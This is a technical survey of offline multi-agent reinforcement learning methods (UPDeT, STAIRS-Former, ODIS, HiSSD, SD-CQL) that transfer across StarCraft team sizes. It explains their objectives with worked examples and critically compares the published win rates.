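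A fourth marine adds one more term to the inner sum. Since neither $\lambda_{i,h}$ nor $w_h$ can be negative, QMIX's condition holds and each marine can still pick its own best action.

### Padding to a maximum size

Alternatively, the designer can fix the network's size for a maximum number of agents, say twelve, and fill the places of absent agents with zeros. Hidaoui and colleagues pad their sequence models in this way. They mask absent agents in the training loss, so that outputs for empty places never count as errors. They also shuffle all the places, occupied and empty, at every update. Without the shuffle, a team of three would always fill the first three places, and the later ones would receive data only from larger teams. Their models have no separate output layer for each task, because a new task would not have one.

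Iqbal and colleagues combine the two approaches, using attention for the varying input and padding for the output. Their version of SMAC gives each enemy a tag at the start of a battle and reserves an attack action for every possible tag. The largest battles in their experiments have eight units a side, so a ninth enemy would have no tag and the agents could not attack it.

Padding is easy to add to an existing network and works well when the largest team size is known in advance. Entity tokens don't require a maximum team size, and they let the network use the same weights for every enemy, which matters more when the training data come only from small teams.

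### Nearly equal attention

ODIS and the method of Liu and colleagues both use UPDeT-style transformers, but with one layer instead of the original two. Jeon and colleagues trained Liu and colleagues' method on Marine-Easy and examined each marine's attention weights in 3m, a source task, and 4m, an unseen one. On both maps, the weights were nearly equal across tokens. With seven tokens, equal weights are about 0.14 each, so a nearby enemy gets about as much weight as a distant ally. Attention averaged over whole battles was also spread out across tokens on all three SMAC task sets.

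An attention layer with equal weights does little more than average its tokens. Iqbal and colleagues had already replaced attention with plain averaging in agents that learned by acting in battles of three to eight units a side. They kept the number of parameters comparable and got poor results.

The history token in Liu and colleagues' method also received little attention. Jeon and colleagues trace this to the way the network updates it. With one layer, the next history token is roughly

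$$h_{t+1} = W^{down}\,\sigma\big(W^{up}(A_t h_t + B_t o_t)\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the current history token, $o_t$ the observation, $\sigma$ a nonlinear function and the other symbols matrices. This is the update rule of a simple recurrent network, which passes its entire memory through the same transformation at every step and so tends to lose old information. If an enemy walked out of sight ten steps ago, little trace of it may remain.

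Nearly equal attention does little harm in even fights between marines, since Liu and colleagues' method won 99% of its Marine-Easy battles when Jeon and colleagues trained it on expert recordings. Jeon and colleagues attribute the nearly equal attention to the shallow network, but a single layer can put almost all its weight on one token if the scores differ enough. The training objective may also have contributed. A lack of parameters is an unlikely cause, since Liu and colleagues' method has 679,335 and STAIRS-Former has 220,023.

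### Repeated layers, two histories and dropped tokens

STAIRS-Former keeps UPDeT's tokens but processes them more thoroughly, using two layers of weights for three rounds of attention. The first layer runs twice with the same weights. For input tokens $z^0$, the first pass computes $z_1 = f(z^0)$, and the second adds the original tokens back in to compute $z_2 = f(z_1 + z^0)$. The second layer then processes $z_2$. One round can combine the facts that an ally is weak and that an enemy is beside it, and a later round can relate this pair of facts to the marine's own position.

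Stacking attention layers is safe here because each marine's tokens come from its own observation. Iqbal and colleagues instead give every agent the same list of all units, mask the ones it cannot see, and permit only one attention layer at run time. With two layers, a marine could receive information about an enemy it cannot see. The first layer would copy that information into the token of a teammate that can see the enemy, and the second would pass it from that token to the marine.

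Jeon and colleagues also replace the single history token with two, one low-level and one high-level, which brings the total to eight tokens in 3m and 26 in 12m. The network rewrites the low-level history at every step but updates the high-level history only every third step. The high-level update uses a gated recurrent unit, a small network with learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep. In a 21-step battle, the high-level history changes only seven times, so early events have fewer updates in which to fade from it.

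After each round of attention, unit tokens and history tokens go through separate feed-forward blocks. UPDeT uses one block for both, although unit tokens describe the present and history tokens summarise the past. To test whether separate blocks help, Jeon and colleagues counted dormant neurons, those whose average activation is at most 5% of their layer's mean. Separate blocks substantially reduced the share of dormant neurons among those that process unit tokens, on which the action values mainly depend.

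The last change, token dropout, applies only in training. The network omits each unit token at random with a probability of 0.1, so that it trains on lists of many lengths. It always keeps both history tokens and the marine's own token, because training is unstable without the marine's token. It also keeps the token of the enemy that the recorded marine attacked, because the network is trained partly to copy the recorded action and would have no output for that attack without the token.

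A 10m observation has 19 tokens for other units. When all of them can drop out, at least one does so 86% of the time. Dropout only removes tokens, so recordings of 10m can yield observations with as many tokens as those in 8m or 9m, but not as many as those in 12m. Dropping a token also leaves the recorded action and reward unchanged, so the network learns to respond as though the missing unit were still there.

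Iqbal and colleagues had a related problem with a forerunner of token dropout. They divided the units at random into two groups and trained the agents to estimate the team's value from the separate groups, so that agents would learn when to ignore others, as a footballer who has broken through the defence can ignore everyone but the goalkeeper. This worked when added to the normal training loss. When trained on the random groups alone, the agents learned nothing significant, probably because they still had to act on the complete list of units in real battles.

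STAIRS-Former's changes bring moderate gains. Removing any one of the spatial, temporal or dropout components lowered the win rate on unseen tasks by two to four points. Training took about four hours on one graphics card, compared with more than seven for Liu and colleagues' method.

### Faults and how they show

Most faults in these networks leave the program running and the training loss falling, so a designer has to look for them. Simple checks will expose several:

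| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Attack values depend on an enemy's place in the list | Swapping two enemies in the input does more than swap their attack values |
| Attention is nearly uniform | Weights stay close to 1/7 in 3m and 1/25 in 12m, even when an enemy comes into range |
| The network ignores its memory | Setting the history token to zero hardly changes the chosen actions |
| Hidden information leaks in | Moving a unit that the marine cannot see changes the marine's action values |
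| The network has overfitted to the source team sizes | Win rates are high at those sizes and dip between them |
| The learning method has failed | Win rates are low even on the source tasks |

Token dropout doesn't always prevent win rates from dropping at intermediate team sizes. After training on medium-expert recordings from Marine-Easy, STAIRS-Former won 99% of its battles in both 3m and 5m but only 60% in 4m.

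Low win rates on source tasks suggest a fault in training rather than in transfer. In tests by Liu and colleagues, UPDeT-m, a version of UPDeT that learns offline and without skills, won 3% of its battles in 9m10m, even though its training data included expert recordings of that task. Jeon and colleagues got 24% for their version, with large differences between runs. The better of two transformers that Liu and colleagues trained by behaviour cloning won 95%, so a transformer can learn to win 9m10m from these recordings. UPDeT-m's low win rates are therefore more likely to come from how it learns values than from its entity tokens.

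## Learning skills by reconstructing recorded actions

A transformer that accepts any team size still has to learn something in 3m that is useful in 12m. UPDeT-m learns the value of every action directly. *Discovering Generalizable Multi-agent Coordination Skills from Multi-task Offline Data* introduces ODIS, which instead learns in two stages. The first stage compresses recorded play into a short list of codes by imitation, ignoring the rewards. The second uses the rewards to learn which code each agent should pick. Several later offline transfer methods keep this pattern or change one piece of it.

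### Compressing play into codes

The first stage trains an encoder $q$ and a decoder $p$. The encoder receives the full state $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ at one step, and gives each agent a probability for every code on the list. The decoder receives one agent's history $\tau_i$ and a code $z_i$ drawn from those probabilities, and predicts the action $a_i$ that the agent took in the recording. *Latent Skill Discovery* (2024), a summary of the method, gives the objective as

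$$\max_{q,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{a})\sim D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{z_i\sim q}\big[\log p(a_i \mid \tau_i, z_i)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i \mid s,\mathbf{a})\,\|\,\tilde p(z_i)\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is the pooled data from all source tasks. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Training for Enhanced Multi-task Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same objective for HyGen, a successor to ODIS that adds practice in the simulator. The design comes from the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that squeezes data through a narrow code and then rebuilds it.

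The first term, the reconstruction log-likelihood, is the logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the recorded action. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

The second term penalizes the encoder when its probabilities differ from $\tilde p$, a uniform distribution over the codes. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which with $K$ codes equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of the encoder's output. For two codes, the divergence is 0 if the encoder gives each code 50%, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it gives one code 100%. The penalty is necessary because the encoder's input already contains the action that the decoder has to predict. With enough codes and no penalty, the encoder could pass the action straight to the decoder.

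### Two codes in 3m and 5m

Suppose the list contains only codes A and B, and the 3m data include four steps by one marine. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| What the marine observes | Recorded action | Decoder's probability without a code | Code | Decoder's probability with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no enemy in range | move east | 0.8 | A | 0.9 |
| Healthy, enemy 2 in range | attack enemy 2 | 0.8 | A | 0.9 |
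| Wounded, enemy 2 in range | move west | 0.5 | B | 0.9 |
| Wounded, enemy 2 in range | attack enemy 2 | 0.5 | A | 0.9 |

The marine's view is identical in the last two steps. The steps differ in something it cannot see, such as whether a distant teammate is still alive. The encoder receives the full state, so its code can give the decoder this information.

In each of these two steps, the code raises the log-likelihood by $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5 = 0.59$. A definite code incurs a penalty of $0.69\beta$, so it is worthwhile when $\beta$ is below 0.85. In the first two steps the gain is only 0.12, so a definite code is worthwhile when $\beta$ is below 0.17. At $\beta = 0.5$, the encoder therefore does best by choosing a definite code in the two ambiguous steps and keeping the two codes about equally likely in the first two. As a result, the codes describe decisions that the marine's own history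 does not determine.

In 5m, the same wounded marine has eleven possible actions instead of nine, and enemy 4 is the one in range. Because the decoder scores each attack from its target's token, it can choose "attack enemy 4" when given code A, even though that action doesn't exist in 3m. Given code B, it moves the marine west.

Code B is the riskier of the two. In 3m, moving west may always have meant moving away from the enemy, so the decoder could have learned either behaviour. If an enemy in 5m is west of the marine, a decoder that learned to move west sends the marine towards it. Both behaviours satisfy the objective equally well unless the recordings include cases where moving west is not moving away from the enemy.

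### Learning which code to pick

The recordings contain actions but no codes, so the second stage starts by using the trained encoder to label every step. A QMIX-style network then learns $Q_i(\tau_i, z_i)$, the value of giving agent $i$ the code $z_i$, and mixes these values into a team value. As *Latent Skill Discovery* sets out, the network minimises

$$L_{TD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{z}^\star) - Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{z})\big)^2\right].$$

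Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the encoder's labels for the current step, $\boldsymbol{\tau}'$ holds the histories one step later, and $\mathbf{z}^\star$ holds the codes with the highest values at that step. An older copy of the network computes the value of $\mathbf{z}^\star$, which keeps the target steady. Under QMIX's condition, each agent can find its best code alone.

Assigning values to codes makes the problem much smaller. With two codes, a team of twelve marines has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ joint choices. The number of codes also stays the same in every task.

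The complete loss is $L_{TD} + \alpha L_{CQL} + \lambda L_c$. The conservative term $L_{CQL}$ lowers the values of codes that the encoder rarely assigned in similar situations. The last term handles local-global alignment by pulling the predictions of a local encoder $\hat q$, which has only the agent's history, towards those of the full-state encoder:

$$L_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat q(z_i \mid \tau_i)\,\|\,q(z_i \mid s, \mathbf{a})\big)\right].$$

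In the example, no local encoder could tell the two wounded steps apart, so its best prediction there is 50% for each code.

In battle, each marine uses its own history to compute a value for every code and picks the code with the highest value. The decoder turns that code and the history into an action. The second stage doesn't change the decoder, so the rewards in the data affect which code a marine picks but not how the decoder turns that code into an action.

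### Win rates on source and unseen tasks

LAMDA-RL's code runs ODIS on the SMAC task sets and on cooperative navigation, a simpler game of moving to target positions. The baselines are two versions of UPDeT and two behaviour-cloning transformers, one of which also receives the reward still to come. Liu and colleagues list results for Marine-Hard over five random seeds. Zhang and colleagues list nearly identical figures for ODIS, presumably because both groups took them from the original experiments. Averaged over the three source and nine unseen tasks, the win rates in Liu and colleagues' list are:

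| Recordings | Source tasks: cloning | Source tasks: ODIS | Unseen tasks: UPDeT-m | Unseen tasks: cloning | Unseen tasks: ODIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 81.1% | 77.6% | 15.4% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| Medium | 50.4% | 62.2% | 13.7% | 25.6% | 34.5% |
| Medium-expert | 41.7% | 38.1% | 15.9% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Medium-replay | 46.5% | 44.9% | 12.7% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

ODIS beats UPDeT-m by a wide margin on every kind of recording, which suggests that values are much easier to learn offline for a few codes than for all the actions. Its lead over cloning is far smaller. On unseen tasks, it is nine points with medium data, five with medium-expert data and about one with the other two kinds. Results for single tasks often vary by ten or twenty points between seeds, so a one-point lead is not evidence that ODIS is better. The comparison slightly favours cloning, because the cloning columns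 use the better of the two transformers.

The pattern makes sense because medium data mix good and bad decisions by the same team, so a policy can gain by preferring the codes behind the good ones. It has less to gain when nearly every recorded battle is a win. ODIS still did poorly on the hardest maps. With expert data, it won 1.6% of its battles in 10m12m and 2.3% in 13m15m, and in 12m it won 58.6%, against 70.8% for cloning. Even these figures may be too high, since Wang and colleagues re-ran the public code and got an average of 21% over the twelve tasks with expert data, compared with 55% in Liu and colleagues' results.

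### Shared codes or task labels

The ODIS abstract describes its skills as task-invariant. The objective encourages this only through scarcity. The encoder has one short list of codes for all source tasks and is penalized for each definite choice. If marines in 3m and in 9m10m both choose between firing and falling back, using the same two codes for both maps leaves more of the list free than using separate codes for each.

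But the loss doesn't prevent the encoder from using codes that only mark the task. A marine in 9m10m that sees two enemies may have much the same view as a marine in 3m, although the recorded teams behaved differently in the two battles. The full state reveals the size of the battle, so an encoder could use code A for 3m, B for 5m6m and C for 9m10m. These codes would give the decoder useful information and could score well on all three source tasks. In 13m15m, the best a marine could do with them is pick C and imitate the 9m10m team, because the codes wouldn't represent separate skills to recombine.

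A designer can check whether codes are acting as task labels by counting how often each one appears in each source task. If code A occurs almost only in 3m, it is a task label. Equal counts don't prove that a code means the same thing in every task. The decoder also receives the history, which often reveals the size of the battle, so code A could mean "attack" in one map and "retreat" in another. A better check is to force the same code on every marine in several maps and see whether their behaviour matches.

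Wang and colleagues trained ODIS on a single source task, so its encoder had no differences between tasks to mark. The results depended on the direction of transfer. After training on expert recordings of 10m, ODIS won 88% of its battles in 5m, while a transformer trained by behavior cloning won 4%. After training on 3m, ODIS won 38% in 5m and the transformer won 82%. Recordings of three marines may vary too little for a short list of codes to capture anything general.

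A single list of skills shared across tasks may also be the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues add a second, task-specific code. Xiao and colleagues (2026) still use discrete codes but let the set differ between tasks, arguing that new tasks need new skills and make some old ones inefficient.

### Codes that collapse

Zhang and colleagues argue that the uniform prior stops the encoder from choosing similar codes for every input. That is only partly true, as splitting the average penalty into two pieces shows:

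$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] = I(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,\tilde p).$$

Here $x$ is the encoder's input, $\bar q$ is the overall share of steps assigned to each code, and the mutual information $I(x; z)$ measures how much the code reveals about the input. The second term penalizes an encoder that uses one code for everything, but the first penalizes any information the code carries about the input.

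With two codes and a uniform prior, an encoder that always outputs A has a KL penalty of 0.69 per step. An encoder that confidently outputs A in half the steps and B in the other half has the same penalty but improves the reconstruction, so always using one code is never the best solution. Giving both codes equal probability at every step reduces the penalty to zero. If the penalty's weight $\beta$ is too large, or if the decoder can already guess most actions from the history, the encoder converges to these equal probabilities and the decoder learns to ignore the code.

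The reliable symptoms of this problem are a KL term close to zero and a decoder whose predictions stay the same when code A is swapped for code B. Counting how often each code occurs will not reveal it, because choosing codes by coin toss would also use both equally. In the second stage, all codes then have about the same value because they lead to the same behaviour.

The usual remedy is to lower $\beta$, or to start it at zero and raise it slowly so that the decoder learns to use the codes before the penalty becomes large. A designer can also shorten the decoder's history so that it depends more on the code.

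### Codes that copy actions

If $\beta$ is very small and the list of codes is long, the codes instead reproduce individual actions. A 3m marine has nine actions, so nine codes, one per action, are enough for perfect reconstruction. These codes are useless for transfer because "attack enemy 2" is no more helpful as a code than as an action. The second stage then becomes ordinary Q-learning over actions with an extra network in between.

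Skill codes that merely copy actions can be recognised because each code goes with a single action whatever the situation, the code changes whenever the action does, and the decoder predicts actions almost perfectly even when its history is masked.

Fewer codes or a higher $\beta$ will help, up to the point where the codes collapse. Zhang and colleagues tested HyGen with different numbers of codes and got the best results when there were as many codes as attention heads in the encoder. They reason that each head can pick out a different feature of play. This rule is convenient for their network, but it doesn't establish how many distinct skills the battles contain.

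Another remedy is to make each code represent more than one action. ODIS's encoder assigns a code to one agent at one step, and copying is easiest at that scale. Chen and colleagues instead define a skill as something a subgroup of agents does together for a certain duration. For example, a code that represents what three marines do over several steps cannot simply copy one marine's action.

### A decoder that can only imitate

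Even with well-behaved codes, ODIS can't do anything that its decoder didn't learn from the recordings. If the decoder always outputs its most likely action, a marine with two codes can choose between at most two actions at any given moment, and neither may be the right one. And since one skill usually covers several actions, as Wang and colleagues point out, picking the best skill doesn't ensure the best actions.

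A team that chooses well among imitated behaviours can still outperform the team it copied. In the medium data for 9m10m, the recorded team wins 41% of its battles, while ODIS won 78%. Cloning alone won 64%, so imitation accounts for much of the improvement, perhaps because taking the most likely action filters out the recorded team's occasional blunders. But in 5m6m, which leaves less room for error, ODIS won 23% after training on a team that wins 28%.

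Training on mixed recordings can work worse than training on either source alone. In 9m10m, ODIS won 80% of its battles after training on expert data and 78% after training on medium data, but only 31% after training on both. Cloning also fell, to 26%. The two recorded teams probably had different conventions, so a marine following one could end up beside a marine following the other. The codes could in principle have kept the two styles apart, but each marine picks its own code, and the objective has no term that makes teammates' choices consistent. The mixed data is still usable, since Liu and colleagues' method won 84% of its battles after training on it.

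A designer can check whether the decoder is at fault by taking situations in which the team loses and trying every code by hand. If no code produces the better action, training the coordination policy further will not help.

HyGen addresses this by continuing to train the decoder during the second stage, using a growing share of new battles from the simulator. On Marine-Hard's unseen tasks, its average win rate was 53% with medium data, against 35% for ODIS, and 57% against 48% with expert data. Zhang and colleagues also ran HyGen on medium data without refining the decoder and got lower win rates, so the extra battles alone don't explain the gain. The method needs a simulator, so it can't be used with recordings alone.

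Offline methods can instead use values to shape the actions as well as the codes. Wang and colleagues do this by learning a value for each action under each skill. They keep a cloning term in the loss to stabilise training, because errors in estimated values grow with the number of agents. The strength of that term must be chosen carefully. In tests of *MARL-GPT*, a cloning loss improved results on the training tasks but worsened generalisation to new ones.

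## Learning skills by predicting what happens next

A code that has to predict the next moment of a battle must include information about the consequences of an action, such as which enemy loses health or whether a marine gets out of range, while a code that only has to reproduce the action can leave this out. Two methods from 2025 use this idea. HiSSD (Hierarchical and Separate Skill Discovery), by Liu and colleagues, predicts the next state of the whole battle. SD-CQL (Skill-Discovery Conservative Q-Learning), by Wang and colleagues, predicts only what one agent will observe next.

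ODIS picks the code with the highest value from a short list. In HiSSD and SD-CQL, an encoder computes the skill as a continuous vector from the agent's own observations. Each method uses the same encoder in training and in battle, so neither needs a separate local-global alignment step.

### HiSSD's planner

HiSSD has an upper level, the planner, and a lower level, the controller. The planner contains three networks. An encoder turns each marine's observation $o^i_t$ and a memory of earlier steps into a common skill $c^i_t$. A predictor $f$ takes the whole team's common skills and outputs the next global state and a summary $l_{t+1}$ of what each marine will observe. A value network $V$ estimates the team's return. The global state is a prediction target, so the encoder does not need it as an input.

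The value network learns from the gap

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma \bar V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t),$$

where $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of $V$. Its loss is $0.9\,\delta^2$ when the gap is positive and $0.1\,\delta^2$ when it is negative, so the estimates lean towards the better outcomes in the recordings. This is a simplified form of implicit Q-learning. The original method applies the same tilt to the values of actions, which average over chance, while HiSSD applies it to individual outcomes. A lucky step therefore raises the estimate much as a good decision does.

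The planner then minimises

$$L_{\text{planner}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t + \gamma \bar V(l_{t+1}) - V(o_t)}{\alpha}\right)\log f\big(s_{t+1} \mid c^1_t, \dots, c^n_t\big)\right].$$

The logarithm measures how well the team's common skills predict the recorded next state. The exponential is a weight that makes transitions with a higher advantage shape the common skill more. Its numerator estimates the advantage, which is how much better the step went than the value network predicted, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight.

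Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so the weights vary little between steps. A step with an advantage of 1 has a weight of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, and one with an advantage of $-1$ has a weight of 0.90. Advantages of this size are already large, because the expert team in 3m earns a total return of about 20 per battle.

The initial objective added the value of the predicted situation to the accuracy of the prediction. Training on it directly pushes the networks to predict situations that the value network overrates. The weighted version uses value only to set how much each recorded transition counts, which keeps the planner close to the data.

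The encoder does not receive the action the marine is about to take, so the common skill must encode what the recorded team usually does in such a situation to predict the next state. In 3m, when a healthy marine has an enemy in range, the predictor must be able to infer from the skill that this enemy is about to lose health, and that description still makes sense in 12m. But if every retreat in the recordings goes west, the skill can mean either "move west" or "move away from the enemy", as in ODIS.

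### HiSSD's controller and the code for the task

The controller computes a second code, the task-specific skill $z^i_t$, with another encoder $g$. A decoder $\pi$ then chooses the action from the observation and both codes. The controller's loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{controller}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log \pi\big(a^i_t \mid o^i_t, c^i_t, z^i_t\big)\right] + \beta L_g.$$

The first is behaviour cloning. The second is a contrastive loss, which pulls together the codes of observations from one task and pushes apart those from different tasks:

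$$L_g = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\,g(q)\cdot \bar g(k_+)/\sigma}}{e^{\,g(q)\cdot \bar g(k_+)/\sigma} + \sum_{k_-} e^{\,g(q)\cdot \bar g(k_-)/\sigma}}\right].$$

Here $q$ and $k_+$ are observations of two agents in the same task, and each negative sample $k_-$ is an observation from another source task. The dot product measures how similar two codes are, $\bar g$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and the temperature $\sigma$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences.

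Suppose $q$ and $k_+$ come from 3m and there is one negative sample each from 5m6m and 9m10m. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. If the scaled similarity is 2 for the pair from 3m and 0 for the negatives, the fraction is $e^2/(e^2+2) = 0.79$ and the loss falls to 0.24. (Liu and colleagues print the contrastive term with a minus sign in the controller loss. Taken literally, that would train the encoder to confuse the tasks, but their text makes the aim clear.)

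HiSSD deliberately learns a code that only identifies the task, which would be a flaw in ODIS, so that the decoder can adjust its actions to the task while the common skill remains general. But the planner's loss does not remove task information from the common skill. The next global state includes every unit on the field, so it is easier to predict when the common skill encodes the size of the battle. The task-specific code must also work in tasks the encoder never saw, and for 13m15m it can at best resemble the code of some source task.

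Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the contrastive loss. Their derivation calls for a KL divergence between the code and an ideal distribution for each task. This divergence can't be computed, so they use $L_g$ instead. They support the substitution with a theorem that the contrastive loss is at least as large as minus the KL divergence. But neither the loss nor the divergence can be negative, so the inequality holds for any encoder, even one that ignores its input. It therefore gives no reason to expect that lowering $L_g$ lowers the divergence, and the case for the loss has to rest on experiments.

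The cloning term has no advantage weight, so the decoder copies good and bad recorded actions alike. Both codes come from the marine's own observations, which the decoder also receives, so with unlimited data it would learn the recorded team's behaviour whatever the codes contained. The codes can still help when data are limited and the test tasks differ from the training tasks, because they give the decoder features it might not learn by copying alone.

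The results with expert data fit this account. HiSSD outperformed the better of two behavior-cloning transformers by three points on Marine-Hard's source tasks and by 14 on the unseen tasks. With medium-expert data, it led by about 20 points on both sets of tasks, perhaps because the codes helped the decoder distinguish two styles of play.

### Which parts of HiSSD matter

Liu and colleagues retrained HiSSD with parts removed or changed. The table gives average win rates on Marine-Hard's nine unseen tasks:

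| Variant | Expert | Medium | Medium-expert | Medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.2% | 48.6% | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| No common skills | 45.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% | 45.0% |
| No next-state prediction | 55.0% | 37.6% | 51.2% | 42.8% |
| Contrastive loss with half the negatives | 60.9% | 46.7% | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| Task-specific skills without negatives | 53.2% | 42.4% | 51.0% | 47.9% |

Removing the common skills hurts performance most with expert data, lowering it by 15 points. With medium data, removing only the prediction lowers performance by about 11 points, as much as removing the common skills. Common skills trained without a prediction target therefore seem to be of little use with medium data.

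The averages and spreads in the row for removing next-state prediction are identical to those the same researchers report in another table for a variant without task-specific skills. Two different variants are unlikely to match in every figure for all four kinds of data, so one label is probably wrong. The 55.0% may therefore be the result of removing either next-state prediction or the task-specific code, and the result of removing the other is unknown. If 55.0% is the result without the task-specific code, then training that code without negatives (53.2%) is no better than leaving it out.

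The evidence that more negatives help is weak. Halving their number lowered the win rate on unseen tasks by 0.3 to 1.9 points, but raised it on the source tasks from 84.5% to 87.0% with expert data and from 64.2% to 70.7% with medium-expert data. The published spreads of 30 to 40 points around the averages on unseen tasks probably reflect the gap between easy and hard maps, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

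HiSSD is not very sensitive to its settings. Using expert data, Liu and colleagues varied the tilt of the value loss from 0.1 to 0.9, $\alpha$ from 1 to 20 and $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1, and the average over the unseen tasks stayed between 59% and 62%. This stability is convenient but raises doubts about what the components do. The average was still 59% at $\beta = 0.001$, which gives the contrastive loss a fiftieth of its usual weight. Part of the benefit of the task-specific code may therefore come from the cloning loss, which trains the same encoder. Expert data also leaves little to gain from distinguishing good steps from bad ones, so testing the value weighting would require medium data.

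### A running robot with one joint disabled

HiSSD has also controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, the thigh, shin and foot of its back and front legs. Each joint has its own agent, which observes only its own body part and those directly connected to it. The recordings contain 100 runs for each of the five source tasks, and the score is the return rather than a win rate.

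Liu and colleagues compared HiSSD with behaviour cloning, a multi-agent version of implicit Q-learning, their own reproduction of ODIS, and TD3-BC, which improves a policy against learned values while penalising departures from the recorded actions. The returns, averaged over four seeds, were:

| Task | Recorded | Cloning | Implicit Q-learning | TD3-BC | ODIS | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
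| Source: intact | 2,882 | 3,188 | 4,384 | 4,365 | 3,678 | **4,451** |
| Source: back thigh disabled | 2,765 | 3,324 | 3,676 | 3,686 | 2,382 | **3,698** |
| Source: back foot disabled | 2,881 | 3,079 | 3,989 | **4,119** | 2,713 | 3,198 |
| Source: front thigh disabled | 2,011 | 1,862 | **2,745** | 2,700 | 2,685 | 1,949 |
| Source: front shin disabled | 3,048 | 1,820 | 4,048 | **4,155** | 3,945 | 3,468 |
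| Unseen: back shin disabled | none | 1,965 | 1,975 | 1,690 | 3,218 | **3,472** |
| Unseen: front foot disabled | none | 3,468 | 3,948 | 3,683 | 3,931 | **4,175** |

Simpler methods score higher than HiSSD on three of the five source tasks, and HiSSD's lead on the other two is smaller than the variation between seeds. The average return over the source tasks is 3,805 for TD3-BC and 3,353 for HiSSD. With the front thigh disabled, HiSSD does slightly worse than the recorded policy, which can easily happen with a method that copies actions.

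The ranking changes on the unseen faults. With the back shin disabled, both skill-based methods score well over 3,000, while none of the others reaches 2,000. With the front foot disabled, HiSSD beats implicit Q-learning by 227, less than the spread between seeds for either method. Skills clearly helped with one of the two new faults, but an operator who cares mainly about known faults would do better with TD3-BC or implicit Q-learning.

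### SD-CQL's skill

Wang and colleagues train a skill to predict the agent's own next observation so that the skill depends on neither the size of the battle nor the reward. A SMAC observation describes enemies relative to the marine, so a retreat looks much the same anywhere on the map. Predicting the global state would require predicting units far outside the marine's view.

The encoder starts with one token per unit, as in UPDeT. A single transformer layer processes the tokens, along with a memory and the marine's previous action, into vectors $E_0, E_1, \dots, E_K$, with $E_0$ for the marine itself. A linear layer turns $E_0$ into the skill $z$, a list of 32 numbers. To predict the next observation, the decoder first rebuilds a vector for every unit:

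$$\hat E_0 = W_0\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + b_0, \qquad \hat E_k = W_k\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(E_k),\, z] + b_k.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the square brackets join two vectors end to end. The marine's own vector comes from the skill alone. Each other unit's vector combines the skill with a partly blanked version of that unit's token, so the skill has to supply some of the missing information. Another transformer layer turns the rebuilt vectors into the predicted observation $\hat o^i_{t+1}$, and the loss $L_{Rec}$ is the mean squared difference between this prediction and the recorded observation.

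The method stops the value networks' gradients from reaching the skill, so only this loss trains the encoder and rewards do not influence it. Wang and colleagues expect this to yield features that are not specific to any one task, although a marine's next observation also gives some indication of the battle's size when many units are in view.

### Separate values for fixed and variable actions

HiSSD's controller copies recorded actions. SD-CQL instead estimates the value of each action given the skill and takes the best one. It uses two networks for this, because only some actions keep their meaning when the battle changes size:

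$$Q_i(\text{move, stop or do nothing}) = Q^{own}(E_0, z), \qquad Q_i(\text{attack unit } k) = Q^{var}(E_k, z).$$

The network for fixed actions has six outputs in every battle. The network for variable actions has a single output and runs once per enemy with the same weights, much as UPDeT computes each attack value from its target's token. Unlike UPDeT, SD-CQL also gives both networks the skill as input. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of separating fixed and variable actions on its own, so how much it contributed to the results is unknown.

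A QMIX mixing network combines the individual values during training and still uses the full state, even though the skill does not. The complete loss is

$$L = (1-\eta)\,(L_{TD} + \alpha L_{CQL}) + \eta L_{BC} + L_{Rec}.$$

$L_{TD}$ is the usual Q-learning error, and $L_{CQL}$ is the conservative penalty on actions missing from the data. $L_{BC}$ is a cloning loss. It turns a marine's action values into probabilities with a softmax and penalises a low probability for the recorded action. If the recorded action has a value of 5 and the only alternative has a value of 6, the recorded action's probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The setting $\eta$ controls the balance between learning values and copying recorded actions.

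Behaviour cloning remains a large part of SD-CQL. Wang and colleagues chose $\eta$ separately for each dataset, using 0.5 for most and values between 0.3 and 0.9 overall. They used 0.9 for Marine-Hard with medium and medium-replay data, and at that setting the method is mostly behaviour cloning with a correction from the value estimates.

### SD-CQL with three source tasks

On the three ODIS task sets, Wang and colleagues compared SD-CQL with ODIS, UPDeT-m and two cloning transformers. In all twelve combinations of task set and data, the strongest competitor was one of the cloning transformers. Each cell below gives SD-CQL's win rate, then that competitor's, averaged over source and unseen tasks:

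| Recordings | Marine-Easy | Marine-Hard | Stalker-Zealot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 97.3% / 99.4% | 63.7% / 64.8% | 75.1% / 68.6% |
| Medium | 75.9% / 71.8% | 46.4% / 42.1% | 23.0% / 23.9% |
| Medium-expert | 80.4% / 75.3% | 53.4% / 51.9% | 65.6% / 39.6% |
| Medium-replay | 73.1% / 49.6% | 46.2% / 47.0% | 22.7% / 17.6% |

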